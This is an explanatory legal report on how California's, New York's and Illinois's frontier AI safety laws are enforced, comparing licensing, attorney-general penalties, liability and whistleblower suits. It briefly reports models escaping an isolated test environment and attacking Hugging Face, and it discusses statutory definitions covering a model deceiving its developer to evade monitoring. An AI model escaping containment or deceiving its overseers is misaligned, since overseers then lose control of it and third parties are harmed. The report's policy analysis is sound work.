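# Enforcing frontier AI safety laws: licensing, state enforcement and liability

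## What does it mean to enforce a frontier AI safety law?

Frontier AI safety laws are statutes that require the makers of the most capable artificial intelligence models to guard against disasters. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one, and the European Union's AI Act has many similar requirements. These laws apply to a small number of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The companies must publish their plans for handling severe risks, follow those plans, and report serious incidents to the authorities.

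A frontier AI safety law needs someone to act when a company breaks it, and legislators can provide for this in three ways. *Pre-deployment licensing* forbids a company to release a model until an authority approves it. *Public enforcement* has an attorney general or a regulator investigate companies and penalize violations. *Liability* leaves enforcement to people harmed by a model, who may sue for compensation. These approaches involve the enforcer at different times and require different proof.

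### What the laws ask of developers

The newest American frontier AI safety law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, is a good example. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the legislature took most of it from the California and New York laws and added the first state requirement for an independent audit of compliance.

The act applies to *frontier models*, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. A *frontier developer* is a company that has trained such a model or begun to. The heaviest duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Computing operations are easy to count, but they are only a rough proxy for what a model will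 be able to do, which nobody can reliably predict in advance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, calls such thresholds imperfect but often necessary and advises lawmakers to keep some means of changing them.

Frontier AI safety laws address *catastrophic risk*, which Illinois defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come about because the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder with no meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes fatal medical advice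 given by a chatbot to one patient, as well as a fall in a company's share price. The European rules also cover harms such as violations of rights and damage to the environment.

A large developer must write and publish a *safety framework*, a document explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk and how it protects the model's trained parameters from theft. It must review the framework every year and publicly justify any material change within 30 days. By the day it releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarizing its risk assessments, their results, and the role outside evaluators played. Smaller frontier developers must publish a much more limited report, covering matters such as intended uses and supported languages.

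Once a model exists, a frontier developer must report any *critical safety incident* to the state within 72 hours. It has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if it discovers that the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Most of the listed incidents involve harm that has already happened, but one covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The act also forbids developers from preventing employees in safety roles from reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation, or punishing them for doing so.

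Under the act, the developer writes its own promises, and the state can penalize a large developer that breaks them. The act doesn't set how safe a model has to be or name a test it must pass. This approach is common. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, compares nine sets of rules from American states, Europe and industry and finds the same core in all of them: a published safety framework, an assessment of risks and measures to reduce them.

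### Penalties, court orders and damages

A *civil penalty* is a sum that a violator pays to the state, whether or not the violation hurt anyone. An *injunction* is a court order to do or stop doing something, for instance to withdraw a model from sale. *Damages* are money that a violator pays to the victim to compensate for harm.

Whether a victim can collect damages depends on the rule of liability. Under *negligence*, a company pays only if it caused harm by failing to take reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, it pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

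The Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, explains how strict liability and negligence can lead a company to take the same amount of care. Let x be what the company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident given that spending, and h the harm an accident would do. The best level of care for society minimizes the total of care and expected harm, x + p(x)h. A strictly liable company pays for both, so it minimizes the same total. Under negligence, suppose courts require the level of care that minimizes this total. A company that spends less must pay for the accidents it causes, while one that spends the required amount owes nothing, so the company spends the required amount.

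In a hypothetical case, a safety test costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 5 percent to 2 percent. Expected harm falls from $5 million to $2 million, so the test is worth its cost, and the company runs it under either negligence or strict liability. The remaining $2 million of expected harm falls on the company under strict liability but on the victims under negligence. Negligence therefore gives a careful company no reason to release fewer models or release them more slowly, even where each release adds risk. Strict liability gives it that reason, and also spares courts from deciding how much care was enough.

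*Preemption* is the displacement of state law by federal law. If Congress preempts the state AI laws outright, state attorneys general will have nothing left to enforce. Under *floor preemption*, federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws survive. According to CSIS, the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 call for a light national framework that would preempt existing and future state laws. Illinois has similarly restricted its own cities by reserving the regulation of frontier models to the state. It also lets a state agency designate a federal standard that is at least roughly as demanding as the state's act, and developers may then comply with that standard instead.

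### Three models and one skipped test

Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, sorts legal methods by whether they apply before a dangerous act, after the act, or only after harm, and by whether a private party or a public official initiates them. Public officials enforce licensing requirements before the act and impose civil penalties after it, whether or not harm has occurred. Private parties sue for damages after harm, but they can sometimes act earlier, as when neighbors ask a court to stop someone from keeping ferocious dogs.

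In a hypothetical case, a large frontier developer promises in its safety framework that before every release it will test whether the new model can break into industrial control systems without human help. A competitor is about to launch, so the developer skips the test and releases the model. Seven months later, a user tells the model to extort money and leaves it running. The model shuts down the pumps of a regional water company. Nobody is hurt, but repairs and lost business come to $40 million.

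Under a licensing law, the authority acts before release, and the developer has to prove that its model meets the conditions. The application contains no result for the promised test, so the authority refuses it without having to prove harm or carelessness. If the developer released the model anyway, the authority would only have to show that it did so without a license, and could ask a court for an injunction. The refusal depends on the authority having known enough to ask for that test. If it did not, it would approve the model and the pumps would still stop.

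Illinois has a registration rule that resembles a license, but the agency that receives the filing does not judge the model. From 2027, no large developer may develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement covers matters such as the company's addresses, owners and contact persons.

Under public enforcement, the attorney general can act as soon as the developer releases the model without running the test. In Illinois, once the framework duties apply, the attorney general would have to prove that the company is a large frontier developer, that it promised the test in its framework, and that it did not run the test. The attorney general would not have to prove that the water company suffered a loss or that the test would have prevented any harm. If the developer had also published a statement that it ran the test, the attorney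 general could pursue that false statement too, unless the developer made it honestly and reasonably. Whether an injunction is available depends on the powers each statute grants.

In the first months, only the developer's own staff know that the test never happened, so this enforcement model relies heavily on the whistleblower rules and the audit. The attack might not reveal the missing test either. It caused no injuries and a loss of $40 million, far below the billion-dollar threshold, so the developer could argue that no critical safety incident had occurred and that it had nothing to report. If the attorney general does win, the penalty goes to the state, not the water company.

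Under liability, the water company can sue the developer, but only after its pumps have stopped. In a negligence suit, it must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. The skipped test helps its case because, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. They also expect companies' own warnings about misuse to make it harder for them to argue that such misuse was unforeseeable, and this developer's framework had described this danger.

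Causation is harder to prove. The water company has to discover that an AI model was involved, and which one. Then it has to persuade a court that the test would have exposed the danger and that the developer would have done something effective about it. Strict liability would remove the argument about care and most of the argument about the test, but the water company would still have to trace its loss to the model. Courts also apply strict liability to only a few activities and are reluctant to add more. The case might take years, and it would probably settle. If the attack had never happened, nobody could have claimed damages for the skipped test.

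A legislature can mix these models, for example by creating a *private right of action*, which lets private persons sue over a violation of the statute itself. The Illinois act expressly does not create one, and only the attorney general can sue for its main penalties. But the act leaves remedies under other law intact, so the water company could still bring its negligence suit.

### When to rely on liability and when on regulation

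Shavell (1984) argues in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* that the choice between liability and regulation depends on four conditions. Regulation here covers both licenses and penalties for breaking safety rules.

*Who knows more about the risk.* Liability has the advantage over regulation when companies understand their risks much better than the state does, because the state need not decide beforehand what each company should do. Developers know far more about their models than any agency does, which seems to favor liability, but *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of frontier AI, stresses that their own understanding is also poor. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, while society depends heavily on them to do both.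 State disclosure laws directly address the gap between what developers and the state know by making some of the developers' knowledge public.

*Whether the injurer can pay.* A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause is *judgment-proof*, and the prospect of damages deters it too little. Catastrophic AI risk is a clear example. A developer just over the Illinois statute's revenue threshold takes in about half of the $1 billion in harm that the statute treats as a catastrophe, and the worst outcomes could cause more harm than even far larger firms could pay for. Inability to pay favors regulation over liability, because a regulator can prevent the act by refusing a license, and a penalty for the act can deter even if it is much smaller than the harm.

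*Whether the injurer may escape suit.* Victims may not sue if they cannot tell who hurt them, or if each has lost too little to bother. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal a person's bank password, where the victim never learns that AI was involved. The difficulty of suing over scattered harms like this strongly favors regulation over liability. But a disaster with dozens of deaths would attract investigators, so injurers are probably less likely to escape suit in the cases that frontier laws address.

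*Administrative cost.* Liability costs nothing to administer until harm occurs, while a regulator has to be paid every year. But Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive. This condition seems the least important of the four, because liability saves only a modest amount when there are so few frontier developers to supervise, and Illinois charges its administrative expenses to the large developers.

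On balance the conditions favor regulation for catastrophic risks, mainly because there is a limit to what a company can pay, but liability is still useful. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) assumes that the regulator cannot see how dangerous each company is and so sets one standard for all. That standard is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Liability leads many of the more dangerous companies to do more than the standard requires, which lets the regulator set it lower. In the model, using both is best whenever liability is weakened but still has some force. Liability alone is enough if every injurer is sued and can pay in full, and regulation alone must control the risk if hardly any are sued or can pay.

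Scholars disagree about which of these situations applies to frontier AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if they could have only one, and they give liability a supporting role, especially while regulation remains thin. The law professor Gabriel Weil rejects that ranking. He argues that the basic problem is that developers create risks whose costs fall on others, and that liability addresses this directly by making developers bear those costs. How well that works for a catastrophe depends on whether the developer could pay the damages.

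### Where the laws stand

The Illinois legislature sent SB 315 to Governor JB Pritzker on June 26, 2026, and he signed it on July 6. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its duties on safety frameworks and audits begin a year later. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, treats the three state laws as a national standard in practice, because developers release the same models in those states as everywhere else.

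None of the three requires a license, though OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. Since then, CSIS observes, the heavier state proposals have failed and the more modest ones have passed. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained its powers to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers, according to The Next Web ("The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...", August 2026).

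| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Enacted; governor signed it in September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) | Enacted; governor signed it in December 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Enacted; governor signed it on July 6, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties begin January 1, 2028 |
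| Michigan HB 4668 | Bill; not close to final approval as of June 2026 |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Bill; under discussion as of June 2026 |
| European Union AI Act | Enacted in June 2024; Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026 |

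## What can state authorities do under the new laws?

California, New York and Illinois all rely on public enforcement, and in each state the attorney general has to win a lawsuit to collect the main penalties. None of the three laws expressly lets the state stop a release. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have expressly allowed this, as would the first version of New York's RAISE Act.

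### SB 1047 and the veto

The April 2024 draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. Developers of potentially hazardous models would have sent the division yearly certificates of compliance, and it would have received reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. The division would have reviewed the certificates, issued safety standards, charged fees to cover its costs and advised the attorney general about possible violations. It could not have licensed models or fined anyone. The attorney general would have had to sue if there was reasonable cause to believe that a developer was breaking the law. A court could then have ordered the developer to shut down or delete the model. The civil penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for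 a first violation and 30 percent for a later one.

Legislators weakened this scheme before they passed the bill. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes amendments that would put the division under a new Board of Frontier Models. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in a public archive of AI laws, reproduces the final text, which kept the board and dropped the division. The attorney general could now choose whether to sue. The penalties were still 10 and 30 percent, but of the market price of the computing power used in training, a narrower base that is easier to calculate. Courts could impose them only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

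The final bill would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Developers would not have needed a license or anyone's approval before a release, but the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction against a release that broke this rule before any harm occurred. The attorney general could also have demanded the developer's full safety plan, including the parts removed from the public version.

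In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected mainly to which models the bill covered. The bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous, and it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. But he also wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable."

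SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and also applies regardless of the setting in which a model is used. It is even harder to adapt to new technology, because the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, whereas under SB 1047 a state agency would have updated the threshold by regulation. SB 53 omits SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, its injunction clause, its board and its percentage penalties. The objections in the veto message therefore explain little of what changed.

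In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. In SB 53's findings, the legislature points to the expert report that Newsom requested after the veto and describes the law's aim as more transparency. Both explanations can be true, since a law based on disclosure was also the kind that the industry found easiest to accept.

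### California's SB 53

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to disasters such as wildfires. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries matter because a company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it.

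The office must review developers' incident reports and may pass them to other agencies, the legislature or the federal government. It cannot penalize a developer or order it to change anything. The attorney general is responsible for investigations and also receives reports from whistleblowers. SB 53 adds little to the attorney general's investigative powers. It gives no right to inspect a developer's premises, test its models or demand the full text of a framework published with redactions. The developer must keep the redacted material for five years, but the attorney general would need powers under other laws to obtain it.

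Only the attorney general may sue for civil penalties. A large developer is liable for a penalty if it:

- fails to publish or submit a required document;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was honest and reasonable;
- fails to report a critical safety incident; or
- fails to follow its own framework.

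The maximum is $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and it does not rise for repeated violations.

Smaller frontier developers also have duties, such as reporting critical incidents, but the act sets no civil penalty for failing to meet them. These developers could include a well-funded startup that trains a frontier model with investors' money but has less than $500 million in revenue. New York and Illinois copied this gap.

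SB 53 itself does not let the state stop a release, and the state would often have no violation to allege. For example, a developer's framework might allow it to release a model that gives substantial help with biological weapons if a competitor has already released a similar one. If the developer describes this policy accurately and follows it, the release does not violate the act. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued that the risk was unreasonable, whatever the framework allowed.

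A developer can also change its framework. In the earlier example of the skipped test on industrial control systems, shortly before the release the company could have deleted its promise to run the test. It would have had 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The attorney general might argue that the old framework, still on the company's website, misled the public in the meantime, but that is harder to prove than a broken promise.

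### New York's RAISE Act

The first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), resembled SB 1047. Large developers could not release a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm." Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain causes. The attorney general could seek an injunction and a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. These sums equal 10 and 30 percent of $100 million, the lowest training cost at which SB 1047 would have applied. Unlike SB 1047's penalties, the act's penalties did not require harm or an imminent threat.

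Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that she had threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. She then negotiated a compromise with its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul complained that the bill's duties were broad and not specific enough. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

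The amendments, in a bill before the New York State Senate (2026), repealed and replaced the entire original article. The new article omits the ban on unreasonably risky deployment, the injunction clause and the larger penalties. A large developer must still follow its published framework, but it no longer has to keep its models' risk below any level set by law.

Hochul's complaint has some merit as applied to the ban. Courts often decide whether a risk was unreasonable, but usually after an accident, when they know what went wrong. A judge would have had to predict a new model's behavior from disputed test results to block its release, and a developer could not have known in advance which risks would count as unreasonable. But a regulator could have made the standard more precise over time. By repealing the ban, the legislature removed the only rule under which the state could challenge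 a dangerous release that the developer's own framework allowed.

In exchange, New York's amended act creates an office to regulate frontier AI inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The office receives incident reports within 72 hours, as well as summaries of risk assessments for internal use. It reviews the incident reports and must consider sending them to the attorney general. It can also write regulations, whereas California's Office of Emergency Services can do so only to recognize equivalent federal reporting rules. New York's office could, for instance, require developers to send it their frameworks, or to provide more information after an incident.

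The department's rulemaking authority is broader than its enforcement authority, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes both as broad. The office can impose penalties only in connection with a disclosure statement like the one Illinois requires. After a hearing, it can charge a developer $1,000 a day ($365,000 over a full year) for failing to file the statement or correct false information, and can collect any unpaid share of the office's costs.

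Only the attorney general can sue over the more serious violations, which are the same four as in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act creates no private right of action.

### Illinois's SB 315

The version passed by the Illinois General Assembly gives the attorney general a larger role from the start. Developers must report critical incidents to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and both must review the reports. The attorney general, who can sue, therefore doesn't depend on another agency to forward them. The emergency management agency administers the disclosure statement, which developers must renew every year instead of every two years as in New York. The penalty is the same as New York's, at $1,000 a day.

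The main penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one, the same limits as New York's. They cover the four violations in California's list and a fifth, failing to obtain the required independent audit. The money goes into a fund connected with the attorney general's office.

The act contains no injunction clause. Its filing requirement, like New York's, does not authorize the agency to reject a dangerous model.

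| Law or bill | Who receives incident reports | Maximum penalty for a first and a later violation | Express power to have a court stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | Attorney general, within 72 hours | 10%, then 30%, of the cost of training computation; only after harm or an imminent threat | Yes |
| RAISE Act, first version (replaced) | Attorney general and homeland security division, within 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million | Yes |
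| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | $1 million for each | No |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Emergency management agency and attorney general, within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | No |

### Are the penalties large enough to deter?

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $128,000 a minute, according to Fortune's "Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter..." (November 2026). A $1 million penalty equals about eight minutes of that revenue, and a $3 million penalty about 23 minutes. Anthropic made an operating loss in the quarter, but the penalties are just as small relative to its costs. For a company with annual revenue just over the $500 million threshold, a $1 million penalty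 is about 0.2 percent of that revenue.

Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $1 billion on computing power for a training run would have faced a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. These penalties are 100 times the current maximums in New York and Illinois, and equal about 13 and 39 hours of Anthropic's revenue.

SB 1047 would have punished fewer violations than the newer laws do, but much more heavily. If a developer skipped a promised test and nobody was hurt or in imminent danger, the attorney general could have sought an injunction but no penalty of this kind. Under SB 53, the same developer could have to pay up to $1 million.

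Whether a penalty deters depends on what the developer gains by breaking the rule and how likely it is to be caught. If *g* is the gain, *q* the chance that the state discovers and proves the violation, and *F* the penalty, breaking the rule is unprofitable only when *qF* exceeds *g*. Suppose a company of Anthropic's size can release a model a week earlier by skipping a test, and the new model raises its revenue by 1 percent. The extra week brings in about $13 million. If *q* is one in four, the penalty must exceed $52 million to cancel the gain. SB 53's maximum of $1 million would cost the company $250,000 on average, and the $10 million in the first RAISE Act would cost it $2.5 million. SB 1047's $100 million would cost it $25 million on average, which is enough, but that penalty would have applied only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat.

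Defenders of the current laws can reply that the maximum penalty applies to each violation, and that one decision may involve several. A developer that skips a test might break its framework, publish an inaccurate summary of its risk assessment, and later make a misleading statement about its compliance. If courts treated these as three violations, the penalties could reach $3 million in California and $7 million in each of the other two states once their duties apply. The $17 million total exceeds the $13 million gain, but with a one-in-four chance of being caught, the average penalty is only about $4 million. The attorney general would need 34 violations to reach $100 million in New York or Illinois, and 100 in California. None of the statutes defines what counts as a single violation or makes clear whether a "subsequent" one must come after a judgment on the first, so courts will have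 to decide how to count them.

Injunctions could deter a large developer more than these penalties, because it may lose far more from a delayed release. The three statutes do not provide for injunctions in penalty suits, but they leave other laws in force. California's attorney general can seek court orders under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. In New York, section 63(12) of the Executive Law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop repeated illegal acts in business. Either attorney general might use these laws to make a developer run a test it had promised. It would be harder to persuade a judge to block a model whose developer had kept all its promises.

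Developers also care about their reputations. A finding that a company broke its safety promises could drive away business customers and government agencies, and could help injured people sue for negligence. The largest developers had published safety frameworks before any state required them to. According to the Daily Herald, OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the Illinois bill, which passed the state's House unanimously. Such companies may follow the rules even if the threat of punishment is small, although they may also have supported the bill because the law costs them little.

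But a violation can damage a company's reputation only if the public learns of it, and all three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. The agencies will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Reputation is also a weaker restraint on a company that is short of money or desperate to catch up with its competitors. For the largest developers, the publicity from a lawsuit probably matters more than the penalty. The laws' effect therefore depends heavily on whether the states can find violations and are willing to sue.

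### Staff and cases so far

Little is publicly known about the staff available for this work. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists." They could help lawyers read test results and internal logs, and judge whether a developer did what it promised in its framework. But a hiring announcement is only weak evidence of capacity, and the developers' technical teams will be much larger.

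New York and Illinois have more reliable funding for administration than California, because they charge their costs to large developers and California's SB 53 does not. All three states have few companies to supervise, so a few skilled investigators could cover much of the field if they can get the evidence.

States can also act together. After OpenAI models hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026, 15 states jointly demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. At least 12 of them had no frontier AI safety law. A joint demand puts more pressure on a company than a letter from one state and saves each state some duplicated work, but it gives none of them new powers to compel an answer.

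No attorney general is known to have sued under any of the three statutes by early December 2026. Only California's SB 53 was in force for the whole year, and the amended New York act and the Illinois act do not take effect until January 2027. During testing, models broke out of an environment that OpenAI intended to be isolated, connected to the internet and attacked Hugging Face. The attack might have seemed an obvious first case for SB 53.

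Yet Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the incident, and that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, considers the narrowing a mistake. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, and a model's deception of its developer counts only under the same narrow conditions as in Illinois. SB 1047's definition was broader. A model that acted without a user's request could trigger a report if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

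SB 53 might still have let the attorney general sue OpenAI, even though the attack itself was not a reportable incident. The law requires large developers' frameworks to address catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. If OpenAI had broken a specific promise in its framework about how it would contain or monitor such models, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

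On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack, but he relied on older and more general laws. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, and none under SB 53. Those laws offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified.

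## Should private parties be able to sue over violations?

Under all three state laws, the most serious violations go unpunished if the attorney general does not sue. A private right of action would let private parties sue over them too, without proving the harm that an ordinary lawsuit requires. In the example of the skipped test on industrial control systems, someone could sue on the day of the release, long before the water company's pumps stopped, and would have to prove only that the developer promised the test and did not run it.

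### Who may sue under the frontier laws

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lets only the attorney general collect civil penalties, but it does not expressly deny a private right of action. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a Future of Privacy Forum chart, that New York's law does expressly deny one. Illinois later copied New York's approach.

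SB 53 does not say whether private parties can sue, so they probably cannot sue under the act itself. California courts recognize a private right to sue only if the legislature clearly intended one. In *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010), for example, the California Supreme Court refused to let a card dealer sue under a law that protects workers' tips. But private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law, one of the laws Bonta used against OpenAI, if an unlawful business practice cost them money or property. California courts have allowed such suits over violations of statutes that create no private right. A business that bought access to a model because of a false safety statement might therefore sue for its money back. The developer would reply that the legislature left enforcement of SB 53 to the attorney general.

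All three laws preserve remedies under other law, so a violation can serve as evidence in a negligence suit. In California, violating a safety statute can create a presumption of carelessness, which the defendant may rebut. Illinois courts treat a violation as enough to prove carelessness unless the defendant answers it, and New York courts can treat the violation of a specific statutory duty as negligence in itself. The plaintiff must usually show that the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm the plaintiff suffered. The developer could argue that laws about billion-dollar catastrophes were not meant to prevent the water company's $40 million loss. The water company could reply that the legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care."

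The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else is responsible for the harm, such as a user who ordered an attack.

Congress may take the same approach. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill, would let the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general sue for penalties and injunctions. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) mentions no private enforcement of developers' duties.

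| Law or bill | Who can sue for the main penalties | Private right of action over safety duties | Lawsuits under other laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Attorney general | Not created, but not expressly denied | Preserved |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Attorney general | Expressly denied | Preserved |
| Illinois SB 315 | Attorney general | Expressly denied | Preserved |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | US attorney general and participating state attorneys general | None in the sponsors' summary | Generally applicable state laws preserved |

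### Lawsuits by whistleblowers

SB 53 lets some workers sue a frontier developer that punishes them for reporting a danger or a violation. They must be *covered employees*, meaning employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a safety-testing team would probably qualify, but a salesperson who came across the same evidence would not.

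Suppose the engineer tells the attorney general about the skipped test, and the developer fires her. She must show that she had reasonable cause to believe the developer had violated the act, or that its activities posed a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. She does not have to prove she was right. SB 53 would also protect a report to a federal authority, to her superior or to a colleague with the power to investigate, but not one to a journalist.

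Next, she must show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal. The developer then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. This standard is higher than in most civil cases, and it helps workers because employers rarely write down that they are retaliating.

A court can order temporary relief for a dismissed employee, such as giving her job back, if there is reasonable cause to believe that the developer retaliated against her. The court must consider whether the dismissal would deter other employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. If the employee wins, the court may make the developer pay her legal fees.

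SB 53 itself spells out only two remedies for whistleblowers, injunctions and legal fees, and Regulatory Oversight (2025), a law firm's blog, describes their relief as limited to these. But workers can combine them with remedies under other state laws. California's general whistleblower law allows damages, for instance for lost wages. It also protects a salesperson who reports a suspected violation, though it gives less protection to someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

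Illinois's frontier law denies a private right of action for violations of any of its provisions, including its whistleblower section. But the legislature also amended the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who reports a violation of the frontier law in good faith. A worker can sue under that act for remedies such as reinstatement and back pay. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules, so workers there depend on the state's general labor law, which also covers contractors. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before the U.S. House, would protect contractors nationwide.

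Whistleblower suits help the state learn of violations by protecting the people who report them, but they do not enforce the safety duties. An engineer fired for reporting that her company skipped a required safety test could win her job back while the model stayed on sale without the test.

### Why allow private suits?

Supporters of private enforcement argue that attorneys general have too few staff to pursue every violation. The office that enforces SB 53 also handles consumer fraud, pollution and criminal appeals. Attorneys general in all three states are elected, and may hesitate to sue companies that employ many voters or fund political campaigns. A new attorney general can also drop a predecessor's case. Private plaintiffs could sue regardless of the state's budget or who is attorney general.

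Bonta's suit against OpenAI shows that an attorney general can be willing to sue a leading developer. But one suit after a widely reported attack is weak evidence that attorneys general will also enforce the law against less visible violations, such as a missing test that nobody outside the company has noticed.

Private plaintiffs would also have trouble finding the more dangerous violations. They cannot demand a company's internal records before they sue, and incident reports are exempt from public-records laws. Without help from an insider, they would mostly catch the least dangerous violations, which are easy to see, such as a developer publishing its framework late or leaving a required item out of a report.

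### What happened with biometric privacy

Illinois has tested private enforcement on a large scale. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans. Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally, plus legal fees. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a mother sued because an amusement park had taken her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass. The Illinois Supreme Court held that she did not have to show any harm beyond the violation.

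Illinois users sued Facebook in 2015 over a feature that recognized faces in photographs, and in 2021 a judge approved a $650 million settlement. The lawyers received $97.5 million, or 15 percent, and about 1.6 million users received at least $345 each.

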